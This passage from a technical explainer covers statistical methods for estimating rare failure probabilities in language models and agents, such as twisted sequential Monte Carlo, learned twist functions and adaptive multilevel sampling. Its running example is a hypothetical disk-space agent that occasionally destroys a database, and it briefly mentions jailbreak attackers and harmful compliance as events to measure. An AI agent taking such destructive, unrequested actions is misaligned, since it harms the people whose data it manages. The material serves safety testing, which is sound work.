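To remove false alarms from the estimate, the tester can have people review the trajectories the judge reports as failures, then multiply the estimate by the fraction they confirm. A second judge is a weaker check, especially if it is closely related to the first. Shen and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol gave the same answer on 52 of 57 trajectories, so they would probably share many errors.

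Reviewing the reported failures doesn't reveal the ones the judge missed. To look for those, the tester also has to review a random sample of the trajectories the judge passed as harmless, including those that splitting discarded early. The tester then counts any failure at the weight its trajectory had when it was discarded. If the missed failures are as rare as one in a million, a sample small enough to review will probably contain none.

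## Twist functions learned from a language model's completions

A judge can only score what it recognises in the text, but a tester can instead learn a score from the model by having it complete many texts and training a function to predict how they end. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, train such scores, called twist functions. A twist function estimates, up to a constant factor, how likely a prefix is to lead to the target event. Their sampler, twisted sequential Monte Carlo, uses the twists to choose which prefixes to copy. It can also use them to steer the model's choice of each token (a word or part of a word), and it corrects for both with weights. The general method comes from statistics, and *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) credits it to Whiteley and Lee (2014). Zhao and colleagues applied it to short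 texts from small models, not to agents.

### The target distribution and the optimal twist

Let p₀(s) be the probability that the model writes the text s after a fixed prompt. The terminal potential, φ(s), is a number of zero or more that depends on the finished text. Together they define the target distribution:

σ(s) = p₀(s) φ(s) / Z, where Z is the sum of p₀(s) φ(s) over all possible texts

Z is the normalising constant, which makes the probabilities in σ add up to one. If φ is 1 for every failure and 0 for every other text, Z is the sum of the probabilities of all the failures, which is the failure probability P. The target distribution σ is then the model's distribution restricted to failures and rescaled to add up to one. If a tester ran the model forever and kept only the failures, each one would appear with the frequency given by σ.

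The potential can also be a graded number, such as a classifier's probability that a text is toxic. Z is then the average of that probability over the model's texts.

Drawing from σ is hard because the model writes from left to right, while φ depends on how the text ends. To choose each token correctly, the tester would need to know the average potential of all the ways of finishing each prefix. Up to a constant, that average is the optimal twist:

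ψ*(prefix) = c × the sum, over all completions, of p₀(completion | prefix) φ(prefix + completion)

When φ is 1 for failures and 0 otherwise, the sum is the probability that the prefix ends in failure. The optimal twist is therefore the value function V times a constant c. The constant cancels out of the estimate, so it can differ between prefix lengths, but it must be the same for all prefixes of the same length.

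### Propose, weight, resample

The tester keeps K prefixes and adds one token to each at a time. Every token takes three steps:

1. Propose. Draw a next token for each prefix from a proposal q, which can be the model itself or a steered version of it.
2. Weight. Give each new prefix the weight w = [p₀(token | prefix) / q(token | prefix)] × [ψ(new prefix) / ψ(old prefix)]. The empty prefix has a twist of 1, and at the last token φ replaces the twist of the finished text.
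3. Resample. Draw K prefixes with replacement from the current ones, with chances proportional to their weights.

The tester also records the average weight at each token before resampling. The product of these averages, including the one at the last token, is the estimate of Z. This estimate has the same form as the product of factors in splitting.

Zhao and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased for any K, even with badly trained twists. Each twist multiplies the weight at one token and divides it at the next, so only φ and the probabilities are left at the end. The proof requires twists to be above zero until the last step, a condition that *Twist, Don't Tilt* builds into its definition. If a twist is exactly zero on a prefix that can still fail, the sampler never continues that prefix, which causes exclusion bias. Zhao and colleagues' networks output the logarithm of the twist,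 so the twist is always positive. This removes exclusion bias in principle, but a twist of one in a billion can still cause severe apparent bias.

The simplest proposal is the unmodified model. The ratio of probabilities is then 1, and a prefix whose twist doubles gets twice the weight. This is close to splitting with a level at every token, but splitting uses only the order of the scores, while this sampler uses their ratios. Squaring a perfect score would therefore make this sampler copy promising prefixes too often, but would not affect splitting with adaptive levels.

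The twist-induced proposal steers the model by multiplying its probability for each candidate token by the twist of the resulting prefix:

q(token | prefix) is proportional to p₀(token | prefix) ψ(prefix + token)

Among all proposals, this one gives the smallest variance in the weights for the next token. The weight becomes the sum of p₀ψ over the whole vocabulary, divided by the old twist, so it no longer depends on which token the sampler chose. The tester needs the twists of all candidate tokens, which a network can compute in a single pass, just as a language model computes all its next-token probabilities. The last token is handled differently because φ may come from a separate classifier that would take too long to run on every candidate. Zhao and colleagues choose this token with a learned approximation of φ and then compute the weight with φ itself.

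### Three tokens by hand

Suppose a toy model writes exactly three tokens, each either X or Y. It writes Y with probability 0.1 every time, whatever came before. The text is a failure if it is XYY, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009, or YXX, with probability 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081. The true failure probability is 0.09, and nine in ten failures begin with Y. (A realistic failure would be much rarer, but the arithmetic would be the same.)

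| Prefix | Probability of writing it | Value function V |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Y | 0.1 | 0.81 |
| XX | 0.81 | 0 |
| XY | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| YX | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| YY | 0.01 | 0 |

The first calculation uses V as the twist, with the twist-induced proposal. For the first token, p₀ψ is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for X and 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081 for Y. The sum is 0.09, so the proposal samples X 10% of the time and Y 90% of the time, and the weight is 0.09 in both cases. After X, the only candidate with a twist above zero is XY. Its p₀ψ is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and dividing by the old twist of 0.01 gives a weight of 1. After Y, the only candidate is YX. Its p₀ψ is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and dividing by the old twist of 0.81 also gives a weight of 1. The third token has a weight of 1 on both routes. Every trajectory ends in failure and its weights multiply to 0.09, so the estimate is exact even with a single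 trajectory.

With the unmodified model as the proposal, the same twist gives a noisier estimate. Ten trajectories would typically start with nine Xs and one Y. The weights are 0.01 for each X and 0.81 for the Y, so they average 0.09, and resampling fills about nine of the ten places with copies of the Y trajectory. But other batches of ten will contain no Y, or two, so the estimate varies from run to run.

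Now suppose training wrongly gives Y a twist of 0.0001 instead of 0.81, while all the other twists are correct. For the first token, p₀ψ is still 0.009 for X but only 0.00001 for Y, so the sampler chooses Y about once in 900 trajectories. The first weight is 0.00901. A trajectory that starts with Y gets a second weight of 0.81/0.0001, or 8,100, to make up for how rarely the sampler chooses Y.

| Failure | Chance of proposing it, right twist | Total weight, right twist | Chance of proposing it, wrong twist | Total weight, wrong twist |
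|---|---|---|---|---|
| XYY | 10% | 0.09 | 99.89% | 0.00901 |
| YXX | 90% | 0.09 | 0.11% | 73 |

The average weight is still 0.09, so the estimate is unbiased, but it varies widely between runs. Resampling would not help here. Without it, in 89% of runs of 100 trajectories, no trajectory starts with Y, and the estimate is 0.00901, a tenth of the true value. If one trajectory starts with Y, the estimate is 0.74, about eight times the true value. If two do, it is 1.47, which is impossible for a probability.

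The low estimates also appear to have no random error, because all 100 weights in the run are equal. The weights would be equal with the right twist too, and testers normally read equal weights as a sign that the sampler matches the target. The effective sample size, a common diagnostic, is (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), which would be 100 out of 100 in both cases.

The wrong twist is also much worse than no twist. In 100 ordinary runs of the toy model, the tester would expect nine failures, eight of them starting with Y, and the relative error would be 32%. With the wrong twist, the relative error is 270%. For plain splitting, the theorem by Cérou, Delyon and colleagues shows that the worst score at most doubles the variance of naive Monte Carlo, but a steered proposal has no such limit. Each time the twist for Y is halved, the variance roughly doubles, because the sampler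 moves trajectories away from the route that causes most failures.

### Contrastive twist learning

Zhao and colleagues train the twists with a method they call contrastive twist learning, which compares two distributions over prefixes at each length of t tokens. The first, σₜ, is the distribution of prefixes of the target texts. The second, πₜ, is the distribution given by the current twists, and is proportional to p₀(prefix) ψ(prefix). Training minimises the sum over all lengths of the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(σₜ ‖ πₜ), which is the average of log(σₜ/πₜ) over prefixes drawn from σₜ. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

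Each update raises the log of the twist on positive samples, which are prefixes of target texts, and lowers it on negative samples, which are prefixes drawn from πₜ. These two changes cancel on average when the positive and negative samples have the same distribution.

If the model fails often enough, the tester can get positives by running it repeatedly and keeping only the failures, which are exact draws from σ. Otherwise, the tester can draw complete texts with the current sampler and weight them by the true potential φ. Each text supplies a positive prefix at every length. The negatives often come from the same sampler, but the tester weights them using the current twist of the prefix instead of φ. Only the positives therefore carry information about what counts as a failure, and with a strict pass-or-fail potential, they provide none until the tester samples a failure.

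The direction of the divergence affects how heavily a missed route is penalised. In the three-token example, 90% of target texts start with Y, but under the wrong twist only 0.1% of the favoured prefixes do. At the first token, D(σ ‖ π) is 5.8, and it grows without limit as the twist for Y approaches zero. D(π ‖ σ) is 2.29 and could never exceed 2.31, so minimising it would penalise a far worse twist barely more than this one. Zhao and colleagues choose D(σ ‖ π) because it favours covering all of the target, which they hope will keep the sampler from discarding prefixes that would later succeed.

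This protection works only for routes that appear among the positives. When the positives come from the sampler being trained, a route that the twists suppress will be missing from most batches. With the wrong twist and 100 texts per batch, about nine batches in ten contain only XYY. The positives and negatives are then identical, and the twist doesn't change. When a YXX turns up, it carries about 99% of the positive weight and pushes the twist for Y up sharply, so training would probably recover. But with a twist of one in a million for Y, it would take about 900 batches to find one. Zhao and colleagues start training with all twists close to 1, so the sampler initially behaves like the unmodified model. A route that the model takes fairly often therefore has a chance to enter the positives before the twists suppress it.

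### Learning by soft reinforcement learning

The main alternative uses the fact that a prefix's value is the average of its values one token later. Soft reinforcement learning penalises any violation of this rule, measured in logarithms:

( log ψ(prefix) − log of the sum, over next tokens, of p₀(token | prefix) ψ(prefix + token) )²

At the last token, the target for log ψ is log φ. The name comes from the case where φ is the exponential of a reward. The log of the twist then behaves like the value of an action in reinforcement learning, except that it gives extra weight to the best continuations without ignoring the others.

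Soft reinforcement learning can train on prefixes from any source and doesn't separate positives from negatives. Information about the ending moves back through the text one token at a time, so an error in the twists near the end becomes part of the training target for earlier prefixes. Contrastive learning avoids this by fitting the twists at every length to finished texts. Soft reinforcement learning also weights each error by how often training visits the prefix, so a wrong twist at a prefix that training never visits adds nothing to the loss.

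Soft reinforcement learning has an advantage over contrastive learning for producing plain splitting scores. It ties the twists to φ, so a perfectly trained twist equals V itself. Contrastive learning leaves the constant at each length undetermined, so a twist of 3 after five tokens can't be compared with a twist of 2 after ten. Splitting requires such comparisons because it ranks trajectories by the highest score each has reached. A tester using contrastive twists would first have to rescale them at each length, for example by completing a sample of prefixes and counting failures.

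The logarithm of a zero potential is minus infinity, so Zhao and colleagues added 10⁻¹⁶ to the potential in their pass-or-fail experiment.

### Toxic stories, bad reviews and missing passages

The 2024 experiments used models that were very small even then. The experiment closest to rare-failure estimation used TinyStories-33M, which writes children's stories. After the prompt "Once upon a time, there was a", the model wrote ten tokens. A text counted as a failure if a toxicity classifier gave it more than a 99% chance of being toxic. Finding one such text by direct sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts.

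Zhao and colleagues added a small three-layer network to the story model to compute the twists, and trained it by contrastive learning with positives from the sampler. They then compared four ways of estimating Z, running each 20 times at every sample size. Direct sampling generally found no failures. Using the twists only for resampling, to choose which prefixes to copy, eventually gave accurate estimates but needed many trajectories. Sampling tokens from the twist-induced proposal gave accurate estimates with orders of magnitude fewer trajectories, and adding resampling made no visible difference because the twists were already guiding the choice of tokens.

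Training the twists also took about five million texts (5,000 updates with 1,000 texts each). If one text in a few hundred thousand is a failure, five million direct samples would contain between ten and 25 failures, enough for a rough estimate without any twists. Training the twists would be worthwhile if the tester needed much higher precision or wanted many examples of the failure.

In the other experiments, Zhao and colleagues measured how closely various proposals matched the target. The toxic-story task used 20 tokens, and its potential was the classifier's probability instead of a strict threshold. In the review task, GPT-2 Medium continued the prompt "I bought this" for ten tokens, and the target was a one-star review. In the infilling task, the story model wrote 15 tokens that had to lead into ten given tokens.

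Two of the twist methods in the table train classifiers. SIXO learns to tell target prefixes from ordinary ones, and FUDGE learns to predict from a prefix whether the finished text will meet the condition. The last two methods train a proposal directly, without twists. Distributional policy gradient (DPG) minimises D(σ ‖ q), and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method, minimises D(q ‖ σ). Lower numbers in the table are better.

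| Method | Toxic stories, D(q ‖ σ) | Toxic stories, D(σ ‖ q) | One-star reviews, D(σ ‖ q) | Infilling, D(σ ‖ q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist learning | 1.11 | 1.07 | 0.47 | 8.87 |
| Soft reinforcement learning | 1.52 | 1.42 | 0.81 | 14.96 |
| SIXO | 1.71 | 1.98 | 0.59 | 7.43 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 | 2.00 | 0.77 | 19.85 |
| DPG | 1.09 | 1.12 | 0.57 | 4.90 |
| PPO | 0.98 | 1.32 | 0.87 | 14.07 |

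D(σ ‖ q) matters more for estimating a probability because it becomes large when the proposal rarely produces some part of the target. On toxic stories, PPO has the best D(q ‖ σ) but only the third-best D(σ ‖ q). A tester who looked only at D(q ‖ σ) would have chosen a proposal that covers the target less well.

Importance sampling needs very roughly exp(D(σ ‖ q)) samples for a reliable estimate. That is about three samples for toxic stories with contrastive learning, while infilling needs about 130 with DPG and 7,000 with contrastive learning. Infilling is also the task where exact positives take no extra work to get. The tester lets the model write a longer text and treats its last ten tokens as the given ones, so the earlier tokens are an exact sample for that ending. DPG made the best use of these samples.

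Exact positives also helped on toxic stories. In a shorter training run with equal numbers of positives, switching from approximate to exact positives lowered D(σ ‖ q) from 2.48 to 1.50 for DPG and from 3.22 to 2.68 for contrastive learning. On reviews, exact positives did not improve contrastive learning.

The event in the toxic-story comparison was not rare. Kim, Nam and Lee (2025), in *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, used the same story model, prompt and classifier, and kept each text with a probability equal to its toxicity score. They kept 0.99% of the texts, so Z is about one in 100. They found that contrastive learning became difficult with a stricter target that kept only 0.06%.

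One sample story shows how much the results depend on the potential. Zhao and colleagues raised the classifier's probability of toxicity to the tenth power, which weighted sampling strongly toward texts with a high probability. In the story, a girl who likes to suck her thumb gets it stuck in her shoe and has to go to hospital. The classifier gave it an 88% chance of being toxic, probably because of words such as "suck", "hurt" and "cry". The sampler worked as intended, but the story was a false positive. A twist trained on a faulty classifier steers the sampler toward the classifier's mistakes, and the estimate of Z includes them.

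### Bounds from below and above

Zhao and colleagues also propose a way to check an estimate from above and below. They work with log Z because the probabilities may be extremely small.

The lower bound on log Z comes from ordinary runs. Each run gives an estimate Ẑ, and over many runs these estimates average out to the true value Z. The average of their logarithms is at most the logarithm of their average, so the average of log Ẑ is at most log Z. Any bias in log Ẑ is therefore downward, and a typical run is more likely to understate the probability than the average of Ẑ suggests.

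A single run also gives a weak lower bound on the true probability. Because Ẑ is never negative and its average over runs is Z, it is at least ten times Z in at most one run in ten. A tester who gets an estimate of 0.001 can therefore say with 90% confidence that the true probability is above 0.0001. There is no similar upper bound.

The upper bound needs an exact sample from the target, which for a failure probability means a genuine example of the failure. The tester reserves one of the K places for this example and feeds in its tokens one by one, while the sampler extends the other K − 1 prefixes as usual. Each resampling step must keep at least one copy of the example. The tester computes the same product of average weights as before. The logarithm of this product, averaged over many runs with different examples, is at least log Z. The two bounds approach each other as K grows. A small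 gap between them shows that the sampler's texts follow nearly the same distribution as the target.

The table shows what the upper bound adds in the toy model. It gives the bounds for 100 trajectories, converted from logarithms to probabilities. The true value is 0.09.

| Twist | Genuine examples used | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Both kinds, in their true proportions | 0.09 | 0.09 |
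| Wrong for Y | Both kinds, in their true proportions | 0.014 | 0.53 |
| Wrong for Y | XYY only | 0.014 | 0.014 |

In the second row, the wide gap between the bounds shows that the twist is bad. The weights from most ordinary runs would not have shown this. In the third row, all the tester's examples come from the route that the twist already covers. The two bounds are almost identical there, but the supposed upper bound is less than a sixth of the true value.

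The examples therefore have to be random draws from all failures. Among 20 such examples, a route that accounts for 90% of failures is virtually certain to appear. A route that accounts for 1% would be missing 82% of the time, but leaving it out would lower the estimate by only 1%. Examples that a red team provoked with special prompts don't qualify, and neither do incidents found because they were unusually easy to notice.

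When failures are rare, a tester lacks random samples of them. At a probability of one in a million, collecting 20 failures by direct sampling takes about 20 million runs. Those runs already give a direct estimate with a relative error of about 22%, so the tester no longer needs the upper bound for that estimate. Zhao and colleagues could run the check because their model was small and their texts were short, but collecting 2,000 exact samples for the toxic-story task still took several hours. For an agent, the bounds are most useful on an easier version of the failure, where genuine examples are common enough to test whether the twists work.

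### What replaces a token for an agent

Zhao and colleagues assume that adding a token has only one possible result, a text that is one token longer. An agent's commands can have many results. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) writes an agent's trajectory as a series of pairs, each made up of an action and the observation that the environment returns. The natural replacement for a token is one such pair, with the probability

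p(action, observation | history) = p(action | history) × p(observation | history, action)

The first factor comes from the agent's model and the second from the environment. The optimal twist is still V, but V now averages over the environment's responses as well as the agent's choices.

Sampling the whole pair from a twist-induced proposal is impossible with a real environment. The tester would have to add up p × ψ over every possible command and every possible response to it, and then make the server return the chosen response. Even a sum over actions alone has too many terms to compute, because a command may be dozens of tokens long. Zhao and colleagues point out the same difficulty for proposals that look several tokens ahead.

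If the model's probabilities are available, the tester can still steer the agent's own tokens one at a time and let the environment produce the observations. The unknown probability of each observation cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the weight. After each observation, the tester multiplies the weight by the new twist divided by the old one.

This kind of steering cannot make the environment's part of a failure more common. For example, the disk-space agent writes its script in three trajectories out of 1,000. A perfect twist could make it write the script in all 1,000, each with a weight of 0.003. But if the server alone determines whether the folder variable is empty, and this happens three times in 1,000, only about three of those trajectories would destroy the database. The relative error for this route would be about 58%, which is far better than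 the roughly 1,000% from direct sampling, but perfect twists would not remove the error completely as they did for the toy model.

If another language model plays the user or writes the tool outputs in a simulated environment, and its token probabilities are available, the tester can also steer that model with the same kind of twist and correct for the steering in the weights.

Many commercial models don't reveal the probabilities of all their next tokens, which also rules out steering the agent. The tester can then use the twists only for copying. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) lists copying as one of the two uses of a learned twist, and copying works with any proposal. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) resamples black-box agents this way, but to imitate a better-trained agent rather than to estimate failures. *Weighted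 Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) also draws every sample from the original model and only shifts effort towards promising prefixes.

Using the twists only to choose which prefixes to copy requires a saved sandbox for every surviving prefix, as in splitting, but no token probabilities. However, it omits the part of the method that worked best, which is using the twists to choose the next token. Without that part, the sampler needed orders of magnitude more trajectories in the pass-or-fail toxicity experiment. The texts in that experiment were ten tokens long, while an agent may write thousands of tokens before it fails.

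## Training a score when failures are almost never seen

Training a twist requires examples of failure, but a tester who had plenty of those could estimate the failure rate by counting them. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes this circular problem. The ideal score is the value function, and computing it requires summing over every possible continuation. Even GPT-2 Small, an old and small language model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token texts. The tester can instead try to learn the score from ordinary runs, but if the failure probability is one in a million, a million runs will produce about one example.

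Runs without failures contribute very little to training the score. The disk-space agent destroys the database about once in 100,000 runs, counting both routes, so about nine in ten batches of 10,000 runs contain no failure. A score of zero for every prefix fits such a batch perfectly. The other batches usually contain one failure, which a neural network can fit by memorising that run's wording.

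Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, measured how much this shortage harms training. They drew 50 million short replies to each of 20 prompts from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and checked them automatically for behaviours such as swearing or using a Chinese character. From these they built 21 tasks, in which the probability of the behaviour ranged from about one in ten to one in 100,000. They tried several methods of training a sampler to produce the behaviour, including contrastive twist learning, and gave each method only a yes-or-no label for every reply.

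With small budgets, every training method usually produced the behaviour in fewer than 10% of replies. With larger budgets, almost none of the published methods matched the target better than simply fine-tuning the model on genuine examples collected by direct sampling. For a behaviour with a probability of one in 100,000, a million runs yield only about ten examples. Xun and colleagues trace most of the bad results to the rarest tasks, where the methods found few examples to learn from.

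Failures can be scarce even at rates well above one in 100,000. In one test in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Llama 3.1 8B complied with a harmful request about illegal goods in 0.25% of its replies, so 1,024 ordinary replies would contain two or three such cases on average. With a budget of 1,024 samples, twisted sequential Monte Carlo produced none in any of five runs and estimated the probability as zero.

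### Climbing from a common event to a rarer one

In *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Wu, Summa and Zheng (2026) try to get round the shortage of examples by starting with an event common enough to supply them, then moving towards the rare one. According to Xun and colleagues, the method uses a classifier's score as a curriculum, training the twists towards texts with higher and higher scores.

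An invented example shows why this could work. Suppose a classifier grades finished texts, and one text in a million scores high enough to count as a failure. A tester could proceed in three rounds:

1. Draw 10,000 texts from the unmodified model. Set a level that the top 100 exceed, and use those 100 to train a twist for the event of exceeding it, which has a probability of 1%.
2. Draw 10,000 texts with the help of that twist. If the twist is very good, nearly all of them exceed the first level. Set a second level that the top 100 exceed, which corresponds to a probability of one in 10,000, and train a new twist on those.
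3. Repeat with the new twist. The top 100 texts now correspond to a probability of one in a million, so they are genuine failures. The level has reached the failure threshold, and the tester stops.

This takes 30,000 texts, whereas direct sampling would need about 100 million to find 100 failures. Real twists would be much less accurate, and training them takes many more texts, so the saving would be smaller.

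The texts from the second and third rounds come from a steered model, so the tester must apply the usual weights before using them as examples. Otherwise, the twist would describe how the steered model fails.

The tester also needs fresh runs for the final estimate, because the usual proof that twisted sampling is unbiased assumes that the twists don't depend on the runs being counted. Reusing the texts that trained the last twist breaks that assumption.

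This scheme needs a graded score for finished texts, which is why Xun and colleagues left Liu and colleagues' method out of their benchmark. They argue that most bad behaviours are either present or absent, and that a graded signal has to be designed carefully for each one. For example, the disk-space agent either destroys the database or doesn't. A tester could grade its trajectories with the six-level table or a judge, but the first rounds of training would then favour whatever the table or judge scores highly. The script route scores zero in the table until the data are gone, so it would supply almost no examples in the early rounds.

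When a graded measure exists, a tester may not need a learned score. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) sets its levels directly on a measured severity and moves the threshold towards the target in steps. However, it searches over prompts, not over the different trajectories that can follow a single prompt. It estimates the probability that a prompt drawn from a chosen distribution leads to a severe response, which is not the quantity the disk-space tester wants.

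### Moving the model towards the target

Kim and colleagues also take small steps, but they change the model instead of the target. They first train a twist for the original story model and use it to sample toxic stories. They then fine-tune the model on those stories to make toxic text less rare, and train a new twist for the fine-tuned model. They repeat both steps for a second round.

To keep aiming at the same target, they replace the potential φ (the number that says how strongly a finished text counts) with

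φ_new(text) = φ(text) × (original probability of the text) / (fine-tuned probability of the text)

If fine-tuning makes a story a hundred times as likely, the new potential weights it a hundredth as much, so the target distribution stays the same in every round.

The strict version of Kim and colleagues' target accepted only 0.06% of the original model's stories. Each round of fine-tuning brought the average toxicity of the sampled stories closer to the target's and reduced the number of trajectories the sampler needed. They also measured D(σ ‖ q), a divergence that is large when a sampler q rarely produces some part of the target σ. It fell from 7.971 to 7.030 after the first round and to 7.016 after the second.

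Those numbers look less encouraging next to the original model's divergence, which can be worked out from the other published figures as log(1/Z) plus the average of log φ over the target texts. The acceptance rate gives Z = 0.0006, so the first term is 7.42. The potential φ is the toxicity probability raised to the tenth power, and that probability averages 0.913 over the target texts, so the second term is at most −0.91.

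| Sampler | D(σ ‖ q) | Very rough number of samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no twist | At most 6.5 | At most 670 |
| First twist | 7.97 | 2,900 |
| After one round of fine-tuning | 7.03 | 1,100 |
| After two rounds | 7.02 | 1,100 |

If the figures are comparable, every trained sampler covered the target less well than the model it started from, even though the trained samplers were better at producing toxic stories. This may be because training concentrated on some kinds of toxic story and neglected others. That would be a problem for a tester estimating a probability, though perhaps not for an auditor looking for examples.

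### Measuring distance from known failures

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses another way to avoid writing a score by hand. It turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar inputs close together, and scores it with a "ruler", a rule based on how near the input lies to known failures. A ruler might measure the distance to the centre of the known failures or to the nearest one.

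The rest resembles splitting with adaptive levels, except that new inputs come from a random walk that starts from the survivors and stays above the level. The tester stops when the next level would pass a preset failure threshold. Estimating a probability of one in 100,000 this way takes about 100,000 samples, with 20,000 inputs per level and a tenth surviving each time, compared with ten million for a direct count with a 10% error.

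SCARCE doesn't solve this problem by itself, because the tester needs labelled failures to build the score. These are easy to get in its language-model experiment. Wang and colleagues imagine a population of users in which a small fraction η try to jailbreak a model, which means tricking it into breaking its safety rules. Violations are rare largely because attackers are rare, so a collection of known attacks can supply the examples. The disk-space agent's failure is rare for a different reason. The agent always gets the same harmless request, which rarely leads to a failure, and nobody has a collection of the failed runs.

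A ruler also won't agree exactly with the real definition of failure. Let A be the event that an input scores above the ruler's threshold, and let T be a true failure. Wang and colleagues correct the estimate with

P(T) = P(A) × precision / recall

Precision is the fraction of A that consists of true failures, and recall is the fraction of true failures that lie in A. The tester measures both on labelled data.

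This correction accounts only for the kinds of failure in the labelled set. Suppose the set contains 50 cases of the disk-space agent destroying the database, all by the visible route, and the ruler catches 90% of them with no false alarms. The estimate of P(A) is 0.0000009, and dividing by the measured recall of 0.9 gives 0.000001. But nine in ten real failures come from the script, which the ruler doesn't catch, so the true recall is 9% and the corrected estimate is ten times too low.

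Wang and colleagues also prove a bound that holds at every level, so the tester can stop early. If the estimated fractions are not too high on average, the running estimate has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever exceeding ten times the true probability of reaching the current level. The bound limits only overestimates, so the estimate can still be far too low if the score misses a route to failure.

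On images of handwritten digits, where direct counting could give the right answer, the trained score produced an average error 400 to 500 times smaller than a conventional hand-designed score did. On the internal activations of Llama Guard 3 8B, a model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, estimates from the best-performing trained score were within 2.6% of the reference probabilities on average when at least one user in 1,000 was an attacker. The reference probabilities were uncertain by about 28%, so the true error could be much larger.

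The ruler that worked best on digits did worse on these activations, and a tester with no reference probabilities would need another way to choose one. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring how rarely harmless inputs get scores typical of failures. This measure ranked six families of rulers in nearly the same order as their actual errors, which is encouraging but a very small test. For a second style of attack, the method reached an error of 2.93% after they measured precision and recall again, which a tester could not do for an attack style that nobody has labelled.

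### Working backwards from the failure

In some physical systems, researchers can generate as many examples of a rare event as they need by starting simulations at the event. *Foresight* (Fan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) does this for reversible systems, in which a film of the system at equilibrium would look equally plausible played backwards. The aim is to estimate the probability that a system starting in a common set of states, A, will be in a rare set, B, after T steps. The method starts simulations in B, from which the system usually relaxes back towards A, and keeps those that end in A. Played backwards, these are exact samples of the paths from A to B.

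Let π(A) and π(B) be the shares of time that the system spends in each set over the long run, and let r be the fraction of simulations from B that are in A after T steps. Then

P(A to B) = r × π(B) / π(A)

Suppose the system spends a millionth as much time in B as in A, and r is 30%. The probability of going from A to B is then 0.0000003. A researcher who starts 1,000 simulations in B gets about 300 usable paths, while collecting 300 by starting in A would take a billion simulations.

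Fan and colleagues use the reversed paths to train both a steered version of the dynamics and a twist. For a simulated field that separates into two phases, the steered dynamics alone gave more accurate answers than splitting with the same amount of computation. For alanine tripeptide, a small molecule simulated for 16,000 steps, they also needed the twist to decide which paths to copy. Excluding the initial training, they then used less computation per answer than adaptive splitting when the starting states were close together.

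The reversed paths also include each route in the correct proportion, as long as the starting points represent the whole of B. If 90% of the paths from A to B go through one channel, about 90% of the returning simulations will too. This is a large advantage over training on the first successes found. Fan and colleagues also build their proposal from two parts so that it can follow two separate routes at once.

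The method assumes that the system is reversible, that the researcher knows its long-run distribution well enough to sample from it, and that the researcher can draw typical states from inside B. Reversibility requires

π(x) × P(x to y) = π(y) × P(y to x)

for every pair of states x and y. An agent's transcript only ever gets longer. The chance of going from ten actions to eleven is above zero, and the chance of going back to ten is zero, so the two sides cannot be equal for any transcript that the agent might actually write. Nor does a deleted database reappear if the tester waits.

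In one sense an agent is easier to reverse than a molecule, because removing the last step of a finished transcript gives the prefix that came before it. But the tester would have to start from failed transcripts drawn in their true proportions, and doesn't have them. The share of finished transcripts in B, which would replace π(B), is the failure probability the tester is trying to estimate.

A tester could ask another language model to write fictional transcripts that end with the database gone, and train a twist on their prefixes. The final estimate would still be unbiased, as it is with any positive twist. However, the twist would favour the routes in those transcripts, in whatever proportions the other model wrote them. None of these papers tests the idea.

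### Looking ahead without learning

A tester could also skip training and estimate each prefix's chance of leading to a failure by looking a few tokens ahead. Yang and colleagues tried this with a version of twisted sampling on ten events, each defined by the appearance of particular tokens, with probabilities between one in a million and one in a billion. Their method kept 20 trajectories, looked two tokens ahead, and chose which trajectories to copy using a smooth surrogate for the event based on the model's own log-probabilities.

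On average, the sampler was 0.87 times as efficient as naive Monte Carlo, so it needed about 15% more computation for the same precision. It used no learned twists, so the result isn't evidence against them, but it does show that a sampler with some signal about the event can still do worse than naive Monte Carlo. The sampler may have failed because looking ahead takes extra computation at every step, while two tokens are too few to reveal an event that depends on a choice made much earlier. With only twenty trajectories, an unusual beginning is also unlikely to survive.

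Yang and colleagues' own method, Iterative Unalignment, also uses a surrogate but does far better. It adjusts the model's weights to make the event more likely, samples from the altered model, and weights each text by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. Training needs no examples of failure, because the surrogate gives a signal even when the event does not occur. For token events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as naive Monte Carlo, with training included.

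The individual estimates were still rough, but useful when the alternative is to report zero. With 128 samples each on GPT-2 Small, 95% of estimates for events with probability below one in ten million were typically within a factor of 16 of the true value.

Other methods need examples of failures from the start. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* creates unsafe versions of a model and uses them to estimate the probability of harmful replies with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. It could estimate probabilities around one in 10,000 with 500 samples. Yang and colleagues point out that this method needs examples of the harmful behaviour to build and tune the unsafe versions, and that collecting those examples can also be a rare-event problem.

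With Iterative Unalignment, the difficulty becomes choosing the surrogate. A surrogate for a particular token is easy to write because the model assigns that token a probability at every step. For the disk-space agent, a tester might use the probability of writing a delete command that contains the database's path. Training would then make the agent more likely to write that command, but it would not encourage failures through the script, which never contains the path.

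### How training can lock in one route

In plain splitting, a route that dies out is lost only for that run, because the next repetition starts again from the unmodified agent and has another chance of finding it. With a learned score, the route can remain lost in every later estimate.

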